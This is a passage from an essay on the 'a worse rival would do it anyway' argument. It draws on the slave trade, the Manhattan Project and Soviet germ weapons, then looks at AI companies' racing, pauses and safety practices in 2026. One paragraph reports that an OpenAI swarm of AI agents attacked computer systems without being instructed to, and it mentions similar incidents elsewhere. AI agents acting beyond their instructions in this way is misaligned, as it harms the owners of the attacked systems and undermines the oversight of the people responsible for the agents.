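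Abellan's *If I don't buy it, someone else will* describes an online experiment planned for February 2024. A seller offers a product that harms a bystander, and one, two or four buyers arrive in turn. Each later buyer is a replacement who gets a chance to buy only if everyone before him has refused. A researcher could adapt this design to test the worse-rival argument by making the second buyer's purchase hurt the bystander twice as much as the first buyer's.

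The first buyer could then protect the bystander by buying, but he would also get the bargain he wanted, so the researcher couldn't tell from his choice which of these mattered to him. The researcher could find out by offering other people the same choice with no profit in it. If they were just as willing to buy, concern for the bystander would explain their behaviour, but if most people bought only when they profited, citing the worse rival would look like an excuse.

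## Past cases: the slave trade, the atomic bomb and Soviet germ weapons

Nobody has yet tested the worse-rival argument in a laboratory, but people were making it long before computers existed, and in some cases we now know what their rivals were doing. Defenders of the British slave trade said that other countries would take it over. Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. Soviet scientists made weapons out of diseases, believing that the Americans were secretly doing the same. For each case, historical records give some evidence of whether the rival existed, whether it was worse, and what people did when they had reason to stop believing in it.

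### "France will take it up"

The British Parliament argued for almost twenty years about abolishing the country's trade in enslaved Africans. Opponents of abolition said that if Britain gave up the trade, France would take it up. William Wilberforce, who led the abolition campaign, answered them in the House of Commons in May 1789, in a speech that appears in The Peel Web's *Debates on the slave trade*. He called the argument weak and absurd, because people could use it to excuse robbery, murder or any other crime that somebody else would otherwise commit.

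Pitt gave a fuller answer on 2 April 1792. He thought people seldom stated the argument openly but that it had "a very wide influence". As he described them, his opponents claimed to be as devoted to the good of Africa as anyone, but they proposed to wait because the French and the Dutch would not abolish the trade.

He first replied that people who keep doing harm because they think it will happen anyway should be "extremely sure indeed" of that assumption. (In the worked example earlier, a careful builder had to be at least 92.5% sure.) He also said that if the trade had even a thousandth of the criminality he saw in it, Britain should give it up whatever other countries did.

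He then said that other nations could use the same argument. If every nation waited for the rest, none would ever stop, and the others had a better reason to wait for Britain than Britain had to wait for them, because no country in Europe was more deeply involved in the trade. If Parliament studied volumes of evidence and still voted to continue, foreigners could fairly conclude that the British saw nothing wrong with it. Britain would then "have to answer for their crimes, as well as our own".

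Finally, Pitt denied that anyone could take Britain's place. The French colony of St Domingo, now Haiti, had taken three-quarters of the slaves that France's colonies required, and it was in revolt. Other countries would need £1.5 million to £2 million to buy the 30,000 or 40,000 people in question, and he couldn't see where they would find the money. The Commons voted for abolition by 230 to 85, but only after inserting the word "gradually", and the trade continued for another fifteen years.

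### The humane slave traders

By 1806 Parliament had regulated conditions on British slave ships. This strengthened the case of the trade's defenders, who could now argue that if Britain stopped, its rivals would take over the trade and run it less humanely. That May the Commons debated a bill to stop British traders from supplying foreign colonies. Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer and the father of the later prime minister, said that other countries would adopt whatever Britain gave up, "without any of the humane regulations established by this country", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. George Rose added that the Americans already traded without such restrictions. The following February, General Gascoyne, a member for Liverpool, the main slaving port, told the House that Britain carried on the trade "with more lenity" than any other government (Hansard).

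The speakers had obvious interests in the matter. Peel told the House that if it wanted to philosophise, it should wait until "our looms were full". Thomas Hughan, who had lived in the West Indies for ten years, said in a speech reported in Hansard on 27 February 1807 that he knew of no happier people than the slaves in British colonies, and that if Britain stopped trading, "not one less would be exported" from Africa. Someone who believed that slaves were happy would not need to argue that other countries would enslave them anyway. Hughan's use of both claims suggests that he was collecting excuses, but it doesn't show that his forecast was wrong.

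Lord Grenville, by then prime minister, replied in the House of Lords that an assassin could say the same about other assassins. He added that the argument failed "in its own grounds", because the United States was about to ban the trade, Britain was blockading the French islands, and Portugal had no capital to carry it on. Lord Howick, who led for the government in the Commons, pointed out that other nations could raise the same objection about Britain, so the argument "proceeds in a circle". Buterin complains of the same symmetry in the AI race.

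Foreign slave traders also depended on Britain more than defenders of the British trade admitted. In March 1806 the Attorney General told the Commons that neutral countries were using British ships to supply their colonies, and that even Britain's enemies were getting slaves through British subjects and British capital (Hansard). The defenders were therefore warning, to some extent, that their own customers would take over the trade.

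### Who replaced the British ships

Hughan's forecast is precise enough to check. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807, and SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* database has estimates of how many people each country's ships took from Africa.

| Flag (thousands of people) | 1776–1800 | 1801–1825 | 1826–1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 749 | 284 | 0 |
| Portugal and Brazil | 673 | 1,161 | 1,300 |
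| France | 433 | 136 | 68 |
| Spain and Uruguay | 6 | 168 | 401 |
| United States | 67 | 110 | 2 |
| Netherlands, Denmark and the Baltic | 80 | 19 | Under 1 |
| Total | 2,009 | 1,877 | 1,771 |

Between the first period and the last, the British total fell by 749,000 and the total for all other flags rose by 511,000. On this simple comparison, other carriers replaced about 68% of the British trade, and the number of people taken from Africa fell by only 12%.

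The true rate of replacement may have been higher. The French trade shrank largely because the enslaved people of St Domingo overthrew their masters, which wasn't a result of Britain's ban. If France is left out, the other carriers gained 876,000, more than Britain gave up. But the rate may also have been lower, because demand for labour in the Americas was growing strongly, and Portuguese and Spanish ships would probably have carried more people even if the British had stayed. The historian David Eltis, in a journal issue that Miller (2009) introduces, thinks that without the campaign against the trade, enslaved Africans might have made up a large part of nineteenth-century migration to the Americas, most of them on American and British ships.

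A ship's flag is also imperfect evidence of who was trading. Kaufmann and Pape report in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that slavers easily switched flags when a country banned the trade. Some of the "rivals" who replaced British traders may therefore have been the same people.

Hughan exaggerated, but for forty years events were closer to his forecast than to Grenville's. The abolitionists were right to oppose the trade, but they badly underestimated the competition. Howick had told the Commons that Portugal's trade was less than a sixth of Britain's. SlaveVoyages estimates that Portuguese and Brazilian ships carried nine-tenths as many people as British ships in the last quarter of the eighteenth century, and they found the capital to carry almost twice as many as that in 1826–1850.

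Peel's claim that the rivals were worse is harder to test. If they replaced 68% of the British trade, Britain's withdrawal would have increased the total harm only if foreign traders did about one and a half times as much harm to each person they carried as British traders did. Rules about overcrowding on a voyage could hardly make that much difference, since much of the harm lay in the capture and the lifetime of slavery, whatever the ship's nationality. If the rivals replaced all of the British trade, though, slightly crueller conditions on their ships would have been enough to make Peel right about the first few decades.

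Peel left out anything Britain might do about its rivals after it stopped trading in slaves. Kaufmann and Pape describe sixty years in which Britain cajoled, bribed and, where it could, coerced the other slave-trading nations. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort and that it cost an average of 1.8% of national income a year, mostly in lost trade. At the campaign's peak, the patrols occupied over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that the patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but reduced the trade only modestly. The large reduction came when Brazil, by then the biggest market, passed a law against the trade in 1850, after Britain fought a short war against it that year to bring this about.

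In the next quarter-century slavers took about 226,000 people from Africa, an eighth as many as in the previous one. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with about 80% of the trade's eventual elimination. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, stresses the treaties and the courts that enforced them, which were often Britain's work too. It is hard to imagine Britain demanding any of this while its own ships were among the largest carriers. The defenders of the trade treated their rivals' conduct as fixed, so they overlooked the option of getting those rivals to stop, which is how the trade eventually ended.

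Britain's abolition of the slave trade is a more encouraging precedent for governments than for companies. Britain had the strongest navy in the world and paid the costs of abolition for two generations. A Liverpool merchant who gave up slaving in 1800 would have saved few people directly, because his competitors could have bought his ships and hired his captains. But he could support a law that bound his competitors too. William Roscoe, one of Liverpool's two MPs, spoke for abolition in 1807 and told the House of Commons that the town was far from unanimous in opposing it.

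### Rotblat and the German bomb

The scientists who built the atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first, a far more reasonable fear than Peel's concern about foreign ships. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany, which had some of the world's best physicists, soon started a uranium project. Hitler getting the bomb first would have been so much worse that nobody needed to exaggerate the danger.

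Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, first saw that an atomic bomb might be possible while working in Warsaw, shortly before he moved to Liverpool in 1939. The Independent's obituary quotes him as saying that his first reaction was to put it out of his mind, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease". He was afraid that someone would build the weapon, and it did not occur to him that he would help. He later came to think that an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one, and joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, at Los Alamos in New Mexico.

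Rotblat explained why he left forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). A long extract, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Rotblat Account*, begins with a dinner in March 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said that the real purpose of the bomb was, of course, to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting the Germans, and he felt he was helping to betray an ally.

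Rotblat already doubted that the Germans would build a bomb first, because the Americans were taking so long even with all their resources. In the biography *Joseph Rotblat* he says he kept working, unhappily, because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a short cut. This was sensible, since even a small chance of a Nazi bomb was a strong reason to have one to counter it.

In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. Towards the end of the year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up on one long before. He asked to leave the project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He had never announced in advance what would make him quit, but he acted as if he had set such a condition. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once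 the German failure was clear.

### Why the others stayed

Rotblat wondered why colleagues who had also joined mainly because of Germany did not leave. From conversations before he left and long afterwards, he gathered three reasons. The most common was scientific curiosity. These colleagues badly wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought any debate about using the bomb should wait until after the first test. Others thought the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone.

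He counted even these people among the minority with a social conscience. Most of the scientists, he wrote, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. Bandura would call this displacement of responsibility.

When people carry on after their stated reason for doing something disappears, it is natural to suspect they had other reasons all along. The physicists were presumably curious and ambitious from the start. While Germany was a threat, a physicist had no need to ask whether he would build a terrible weapon out of curiosity, because he had a much better reason. Once the threat was gone, he had to face that question or avoid it. One way to avoid it was to put off the debate until after the test, when the bomb would already exist.

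The war with Japan was a better reason. The argument was that using the bomb would save more lives than it took, rather than that a worse rival would build one first, which few people feared Japan would do. In December 1944, with an invasion of Japan likely, a decent person could have believed this. But the purpose of the work had changed from deterring an attack to making one, and anyone who had agreed only to deterrence had a new decision to make. A scientist who had considered Japan from the beginning and judged it a sufficient reason didn't become disengaged merely because the other reason no longer applied. Rotblat doesn't report when his colleagues first thought of Japan as a reason.

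As Groves's remark suggests, people can also keep using the argument after the original rival is gone by naming a new one. The Soviet Union did test a bomb in 1949, so anyone who stayed at Los Alamos because of Stalin was right that he would want one. But the project itself had helped him get it sooner, through Soviet spies at Los Alamos.

Secrecy also made it hard for doubters to act together. When Rotblat asked to leave, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the evidence was invented, but the security officers still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland and who died in the Holocaust. Glover hoped that one principled refusal would encourage another, but Rotblat's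 couldn't encourage his colleagues because they didn't know he had left on principle.

This account relies heavily on Rotblat's memory of people who made a different choice from his. He was unsure how much credit he deserved, and wrote that he couldn't guarantee he wouldn't behave the same way again in a similar situation, since "our concepts of morality seem to get thrown overboard once military action starts".

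### A secret American programme that did not exist

Germany's atomic bomb project was real, though much weaker than the Allies feared. Soviet scientists worked on germ weapons for years against a rival that had already stopped developing them.

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. NTI's *United States Biological Overview* describes the decision as unilateral and says the United States has had no such programme since. A few months later Nixon also gave up military research on toxins, a decision that Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits to the biologist Matthew Meselson. In 1972 the Soviet Union joined the United States in signing a treaty that banned biological weapons. It then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency.

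Ken Alibek rose to a top position in Biopreparat in 1987. In *Biohazard* (1999), a memoir he wrote with the journalist Stephen Handelman, he recalls that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon had ended the American germ weapons programme. They thought the Americans had merely hidden it better. In December 1991 he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and saw no weapons programme there. He left Biopreparat soon afterwards and moved to the United States.

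A belief like this can survive for decades because each side expects the other to hide things. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Soviet scientist thinks there is an 80% chance that the Americans have a secret programme, but expects them to hide it so well that he would have only a 10% chance of seeing signs of it. If he sees none, he should lower his estimate only to 78%. If he could visit the laboratories, and a visit had a 90% chance of exposing a real programme, finding nothing should lower it to 29%.

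The Soviet government could hardly ask for such visits, because the Americans would have wanted to inspect Soviet laboratories in return. By hiding its own programme, the government also kept its scientists from the evidence that would have corrected them. The scientists knew that their own country had signed the treaty and cheated, which made it easy to believe that the United States had done the same. The United States also continued to study dangerous germs to defend against them, and outsiders have difficulty distinguishing such research from the early stages of making a weapon.

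Alibek's story needs some caution, because a sincere fear of the Americans is a more flattering explanation for his career than ambition. The Los Angeles Times (2007) profiled him as a man who was selling the threat of bioterrorism. Tucker (1999), in *Biological weapons in the former Soviet Union*, interviewed him about the programme and the treaty's effect on it, but an interview can't establish what he privately believed in the 1980s. Even if the scientists sincerely believed in an American programme, their superiors may not have, and may simply have found their staff's belief useful.

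Even if the Americans had been cheating, the Soviet scientists would still have needed reason to think that germ weapons would protect their country. A stockpile of anthrax doesn't protect anyone from another country's plague. At most it may deter an attack, and the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons for that. The work also endangered Soviet citizens. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Alibek concluded from his own research that the Soviet army had used tularemia, a serious infectious disease, against German troops in the Second World War. By his account, the wind changed and the disease spread to Soviet soldiers and civilians too.

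A weapons scientist who protested in 1969, when Nixon gave up American germ weapons, that the Soviets would carry on would have been right. They carried on for two decades and on a larger scale than before. Yet it's hard to find any harm that the United States suffered because it no longer had germ weapons, so the existence of a worse rival did not make competing useful.

### What is missing from the record

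These three cases show that particular mistakes are possible, but they were chosen because they are famous and well documented, so they can't show how often the argument is right. Peel was largely right that others would take over the slave trade, but he still missed the best option. Most of the scientists who had joined the atomic bomb project because of Germany stayed after the German threat had gone. If Alibek describes his colleagues accurately, they sincerely believed in a rival that did not exist.

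The way these cases came to light may also make the argument look worse than it is. Rotblat wrote a memoir about leaving, while a physicist who stayed for good reasons had less to explain. Alibek could publish his memoir because he had moved to the United States, which he once thought was violating the germ weapons treaty. The slave trade was an enormous and certain evil, so everyone who defended it now looks wicked or foolish, even if they were right that Portugal would continue it.

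When the argument is right, there may be no evidence that it was. If George took the job in the weapons laboratory and quietly slowed the work down, historians could not point to the nerve gas that his zealous rival would have made. Oskar Schindler is well known partly because the people he saved knew what would have happened to them and could say so. People saved from an AI catastrophe by a careful company would not know they had been saved, and the company would look just like one whose rivals had never been dangerous.

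Turning down a dangerous job can also be a mistake. A conscientious person who refuses may leave the work to someone who does terrible damage, and few people will ever trace the damage back to the refusal. In 1943 nobody at Los Alamos could have known whether Germany had given up on the bomb or was a year ahead. If Germany had been a year ahead, Rotblat would be famous for joining the project rather than for leaving it.

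## Whether one AI company's restraint changes what its rivals do

Rotblat and his colleagues had to guess how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. AI companies can judge their rivals far better, because they all sell their models to the public and anyone can test them. The tests show fairly well how soon a rival would build what a careful company declined to build. It is harder to find out whether the rival would build it less safely, and harder still whether one company's restraint would lead the others to slow down.

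### How far apart the developers are

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, scores them on an index that combines nine sets of tasks in science, coding, office work and general knowledge. Its page on *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model, Anthropic's best public one, first with 65 points. Two of its reports from November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, rank OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third with 61. The order depends on the test, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law.

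Rankings also change quickly. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's best model and eight ahead of Google's. If Anthropic had stopped releasing models that day, both rivals would have overtaken it by 18 November. Each release follows months of work, so Google took longer than those three weeks to catch up. But the leading American companies are close enough that one could replace another within weeks.

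If all three stopped, the next developer might well be Chinese. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on a scale designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight models were two to six months behind when they were released.

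Other methods give slightly longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). The research group Epoch AI, which Mozilla quotes, puts the average gap at about four months. In a reply to *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, another user read Epoch's index as showing that Kimi K3.1 Pro was six months behind when it was released in October.

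The real gap may be larger than it appears from public scores. In October, Artificial Analysis revised its index so that 60% of it relied on private questions or answers, and the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Companies can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests may reveal weaknesses that public tests miss. But the revision also added scientific research tasks, on which open-weight models did especially badly, so it is unclear which change widened the gap more. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

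All these figures come from a world in which rivals have leaders to follow. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), LessWrong user Roger Dearnaley suggests that Chinese companies have started to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder. If he is right, the followers owe some of their progress to the leaders' models. They can also see from those models what is possible, which helps them decide what to try. A rival 93 days behind a model might therefore have needed much longer to match it if nobody had gone first.

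### What a few months can buy

Rivals are a few months apart, so someone else would probably build the technology, which supports the first premise of the worse-rival argument. But such a small gap also limits what a careful company can do with its lead. Anthropic's three-point lead over OpenAI gives it far less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work, or the long lead that Plan C needs.

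The American companies can slow down for longer if they act together. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that they are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Abu Baker concludes that they could slow down for a month or so without losing their lead over China, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would need to agree to the first stages of a slowdown. This is plausible, at least if the companies can stop anyone from stealing the leading models. If so, competition with China doesn't justify refusing a short joint pause, though it might justify refusing a long one.

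### The six-week training delay

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision, and calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

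Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project used their model of AI progress to estimate that a six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or roughly 6% of the delay. They think this is a slight underestimate.

The small figure depends on assuming that only the training run is delayed, while research and development continue. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods during those weeks, with help from its existing models, and presumably use what they find when the run begins. The run should then be more productive than it would have been in November, which makes up for most of the lost time.

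The AI Futures Project expects more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop the next one. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is experimenting with 14 days. The table gives the project's median estimates.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
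| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

A waiting period has a larger effect because it delays the use of every new model in research. The estimates are generous, however. The 14-day estimate assumes that the wait stays in force throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. The estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland also stresses that the figures for the longer wait are the middle of a very wide range. He would like a longer waiting period, and sees more promise than Amodei does in capping the computing power companies use for AI research.

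None of these figures measures safety directly. If Anthropic uses six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay may be worth far more than three days, since a thief would wipe out the company's lead at once. The estimate suggests that the timing of one training run adds little to the risk from a faster race, but it is much weaker evidence about everything else a frontier company does to speed up the field.

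Some people doubt that the delay is a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic has just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another replies that Amodei has made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose him if it were false. Outsiders can't settle this from which models Anthropic sells.

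### How different the safeguards are

If one company stops, being replaced by a rival matters much less when the rival is about as careful. Dearnaley uses a rough example to defend Anthropic's choice not to stop alone. If AI has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% when anyone else in the race does, then stopping is a bad bet. The arithmetic is fine, but it depends on the assumed difference of twenty percentage points between Anthropic and its rivals.

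Independent comparisons show a smaller difference, at least among the leaders. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, asks outside experts to grade companies for its *AI Safety Index*. In July 2025 Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. In December Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta and Musk's xAI got a D both times. No company in either edition got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI it could not control.

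These grades can't be converted into probabilities, and they depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a company that publishes a lot may get a better grade without being much safer. But if the grades are roughly right, the big drop in safety comes after third place. They therefore support the claim that the three leaders should not leave the field to xAI or Meta more strongly than the claim that Anthropic must not leave it to OpenAI.

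The swarm of agents that attacked computer systems without being instructed to belonged to OpenAI, but Amodei thinks it would be a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure. He says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier AI company should act as if this one had happened to it. His attitude is responsible, but it also makes it harder to justify Anthropic by pointing to OpenAI's carelessness.

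Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that better safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones, but he thinks the industry's best standards are still "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, being the most careful company today might help very little when superintelligence is developed. It might still help somewhat, because a company that has spent years studying its models' failures may be quicker to notice a new one.

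### Who backed the call to slow down

Amodei published his call to slow the pace of AI on 12 September 2026. According to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), Altman and Musk quickly supported it, and Hassabis supported it more cautiously. The Trump White House pushed back. Goertzel, an AI researcher, is critical of the proposal, so he had little reason to exaggerate the support for it.

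One company took a responsible position and its rivals joined it within days, as the race to the top predicts, but they may all have been responding to the same events. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its investigation of OpenAI's swarm on 26 August. Coxon resigned on 8 September. Amodei gives two reasons for writing, the incident and the sudden acceleration of AI research since the summer.

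Altman knew about all of this too, and the agents belonged to his company. He might have called for a slower pace that autumn even if Anthropic had never existed. A chief executive who supports a slowdown that binds everyone also gives up very little until it happens. The employees' statement describes companies as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that pressure is a reason to sign a joint appeal and then wait for the others.

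The agreement does weaken one version of the worse-rival argument. A company can't easily claim that its rivals would race no matter what when their leaders have publicly asked for a way to stop. Those leaders might be insincere, but the only way to find out is to offer them what they asked for.

### Which practices spread

Copying is easier to distinguish from a common response to the same pressure when a practice is burdensome and has an unusual form. Safety frameworks are an early example. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The order fits the race to the top, but the British government had also asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google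 had another reason to write one.

The best recent case is embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea and called on governments to require it of other companies. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff this access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

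This looks more like copying than the speeches do. About two months later, OpenAI adopted the same unusual arrangement, with one of the same evaluators and nearly the same name, although its assessors each work within an agreed scope and OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. OpenAI also had a strong reason of its own to let outsiders in after the incident, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic probably made OpenAI's decision easier by showing that a company could let evaluators in and still compete, but nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have done it anyway.

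Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that embedded evaluators are worth much, however many companies adopt them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas METR can't impose any. He also thinks Amodei's moral concerns can't be aligned with his self-interest, and observes that Amodei was worried about AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. Still, an evaluator without legal powers can publish what it finds, which may embarrass a company into changing course, though it is unlikely to stop one that is willing to accept the embarrassment.

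Mowshowitz likes Amodei's habit of asking recruits to tell rivals why they chose Anthropic, but sees how it could mislead them. Candidates who want to seem a good fit at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't much care about, and a rival may then adopt it, wrongly believing it attracts talent. He thinks the results are usually good. But if rivals copy a practice only to win recruits, they may drop it once they learn recruits care more about pay.

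Carelessness can spread in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The revision adopts the no-difference argument, with some sensible conditions. Speed also spreads, as Mowshowitz points out, so a rival can copy both Anthropic's safety practices and its haste.

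There is therefore reasonably good evidence that safety practices spread, but little evidence that slowing down does. A rival can publish a policy or admit six evaluators without falling far behind in the race, whereas a delay would set it back more. Rivals have also hardly had time to match Anthropic's delay, which Amodei announced only on 30 November.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Scott Alexander objects that an unconditional halt takes the most worried people out of the race whether or not anyone else stops, and the measured gaps strengthen his objection. If Anthropic halted alone, its rivals would pass it within weeks, and after a year it would have little left to bargain with. In the reply that Pace quotes, Alexander says that if governments won't agree to a global pause, his second choice is a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves.

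Irving thinks a single company could pause without an agreement, and resume training if nobody followed. It might stop only its frontier training runs, or also its smaller-scale research into more capable models. It could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which would be much easier than finding a definition that suits every company, and offer to adapt its rules later so that others could join.

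Whether this is a good bet depends on how likely rivals are to follow and how much the company loses if they don't. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company pauses for six weeks. If its rivals join, everyone slows down for 26 weeks. If they don't, the company resumes six weeks behind where it would have been. Call the chance that they join *c*. If a week of general slowdown is worth as much as a week of the company's own lead, the pause is worthwhile when

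26*c* > 6(1 − *c*)

which means a chance of at least 19%. Alexander might say that a careful company's lead is more precious than that. If a week of it is worth three weeks of general slowdown, the chance has to be at least 41%. The calculation leaves out any alignment work that the staff do during the pause, which would make it a better bet.

The AI Futures Project's estimate suggests that a company may lose days instead of weeks if it stops only its big training runs and continues its research. But a pause that sets a company back so little is less likely to persuade anyone. Rivals who read that the delay amounts to three days may reasonably conclude that Anthropic is still racing. Irving's stricter version, which stops the smaller research too, would be more convincing because the company would lose more time.

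The company must also be able to tell whether its rivals have joined, and Irving warns that the evidence may be ambiguous. A rival that releases nothing for six weeks may have stopped training, or it may be training a very large model. Embedded evaluators could help. Amodei calls them the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If both companies let METR report on whether training had stopped, each would have better evidence than the other's press releases.

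Anthropic's delay is not a conditional pause. Amodei gave reasons unrelated to what rivals might do, and he did not offer to extend the delay if they joined in. The delay would not assure a chief executive at OpenAI or Google who wanted to slow down that Anthropic would still be waiting in February. If no rival has slowed down by January, that will be weak evidence about how rivals would respond to an actual offer of a conditional pause.

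## How to tell a sound use from a self-serving one

Anthropic's six-week delay might show real concern, or it might be a way to look concerned without giving up much. Outsiders face the same difficulty whenever a builder says a rival would be worse. They have to judge both the argument and the builder's reasons for believing it.

### One claim in four situations

Suppose a laboratory director applies to study samples of a dangerous virus. He tells the authorities that if they refuse, the samples will go to a careless laboratory instead. He might say this in any of four situations.

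| | He believes it because of the evidence | He believes it because he wants the samples |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is correct | He has read the other laboratory's inspection reports, which record two recent leaks. | He has never looked at the reports, but they do record two recent leaks. |
| The argument is incorrect | He has read reports of two leaks, but the inspectors had confused two laboratories with similar names. | He has never looked at the reports, which show that the other laboratory is safer than his. |

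The director's words are the same each time. If the authorities had accurate reports of their own and only one decision to make, they could check whether he was right and ignore his motives. His motives matter when he knows things the authorities can't check, or when the facts may change. A director who simply wanted the samples would keep asking for them even after the other laboratory had replaced its leaking equipment.

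People's motives are usually more mixed. An AI researcher may have good evidence that a rival is careless and also own shares worth millions, and she may not know which is her reason for staying at the company. Outsiders can't know either, but they can ask what she would do differently if the evidence mattered more to her than the shares.

### Six tests

Nobody has validated a method for doing this. The following six tests are a synthesis of points that philosophers, politicians and critics of AI companies have made about the argument:

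1. The builder states the premises so that other people could find them false.
2. Someone without a stake checks the builder's judgement.
3. The builder accepts real costs.
4. The builder supports rules that would bind it as well as its rivals.
5. The builder would accept the same argument from a rival.
6. The builder sets a stopping condition in advance and keeps to it.

Agreeing with the worse-rival argument doesn't by itself count against anyone on these tests, though it would on the questionnaires that Dahl and Waltzer criticised. Each test requires something that people with good evidence should be able to provide more easily than people who need an excuse.

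Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of sincere companies would pass a given test, and so would 40% of self-serving ones. Someone who initially thought a company was equally likely to be sincere or self-serving should be 67% confident that it is sincere after one pass. Six passes would raise this to 98% if the tests were independent, but they aren't, because a company that cares about its reputation might pass several of them for that reason alone.

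### Claims that others can check

"Our rivals are less careful than we are" is hard to refute because it isn't clear what being careful involves. "Within a year, this rival will release a model that can help to make a biological weapon, with no filters to prevent it" could be proved false once the year is up. Someone who reached her view by looking at evidence should be able to state it precisely, since she knows which facts persuaded her, while someone who needs the belief has a motive to keep it vague.

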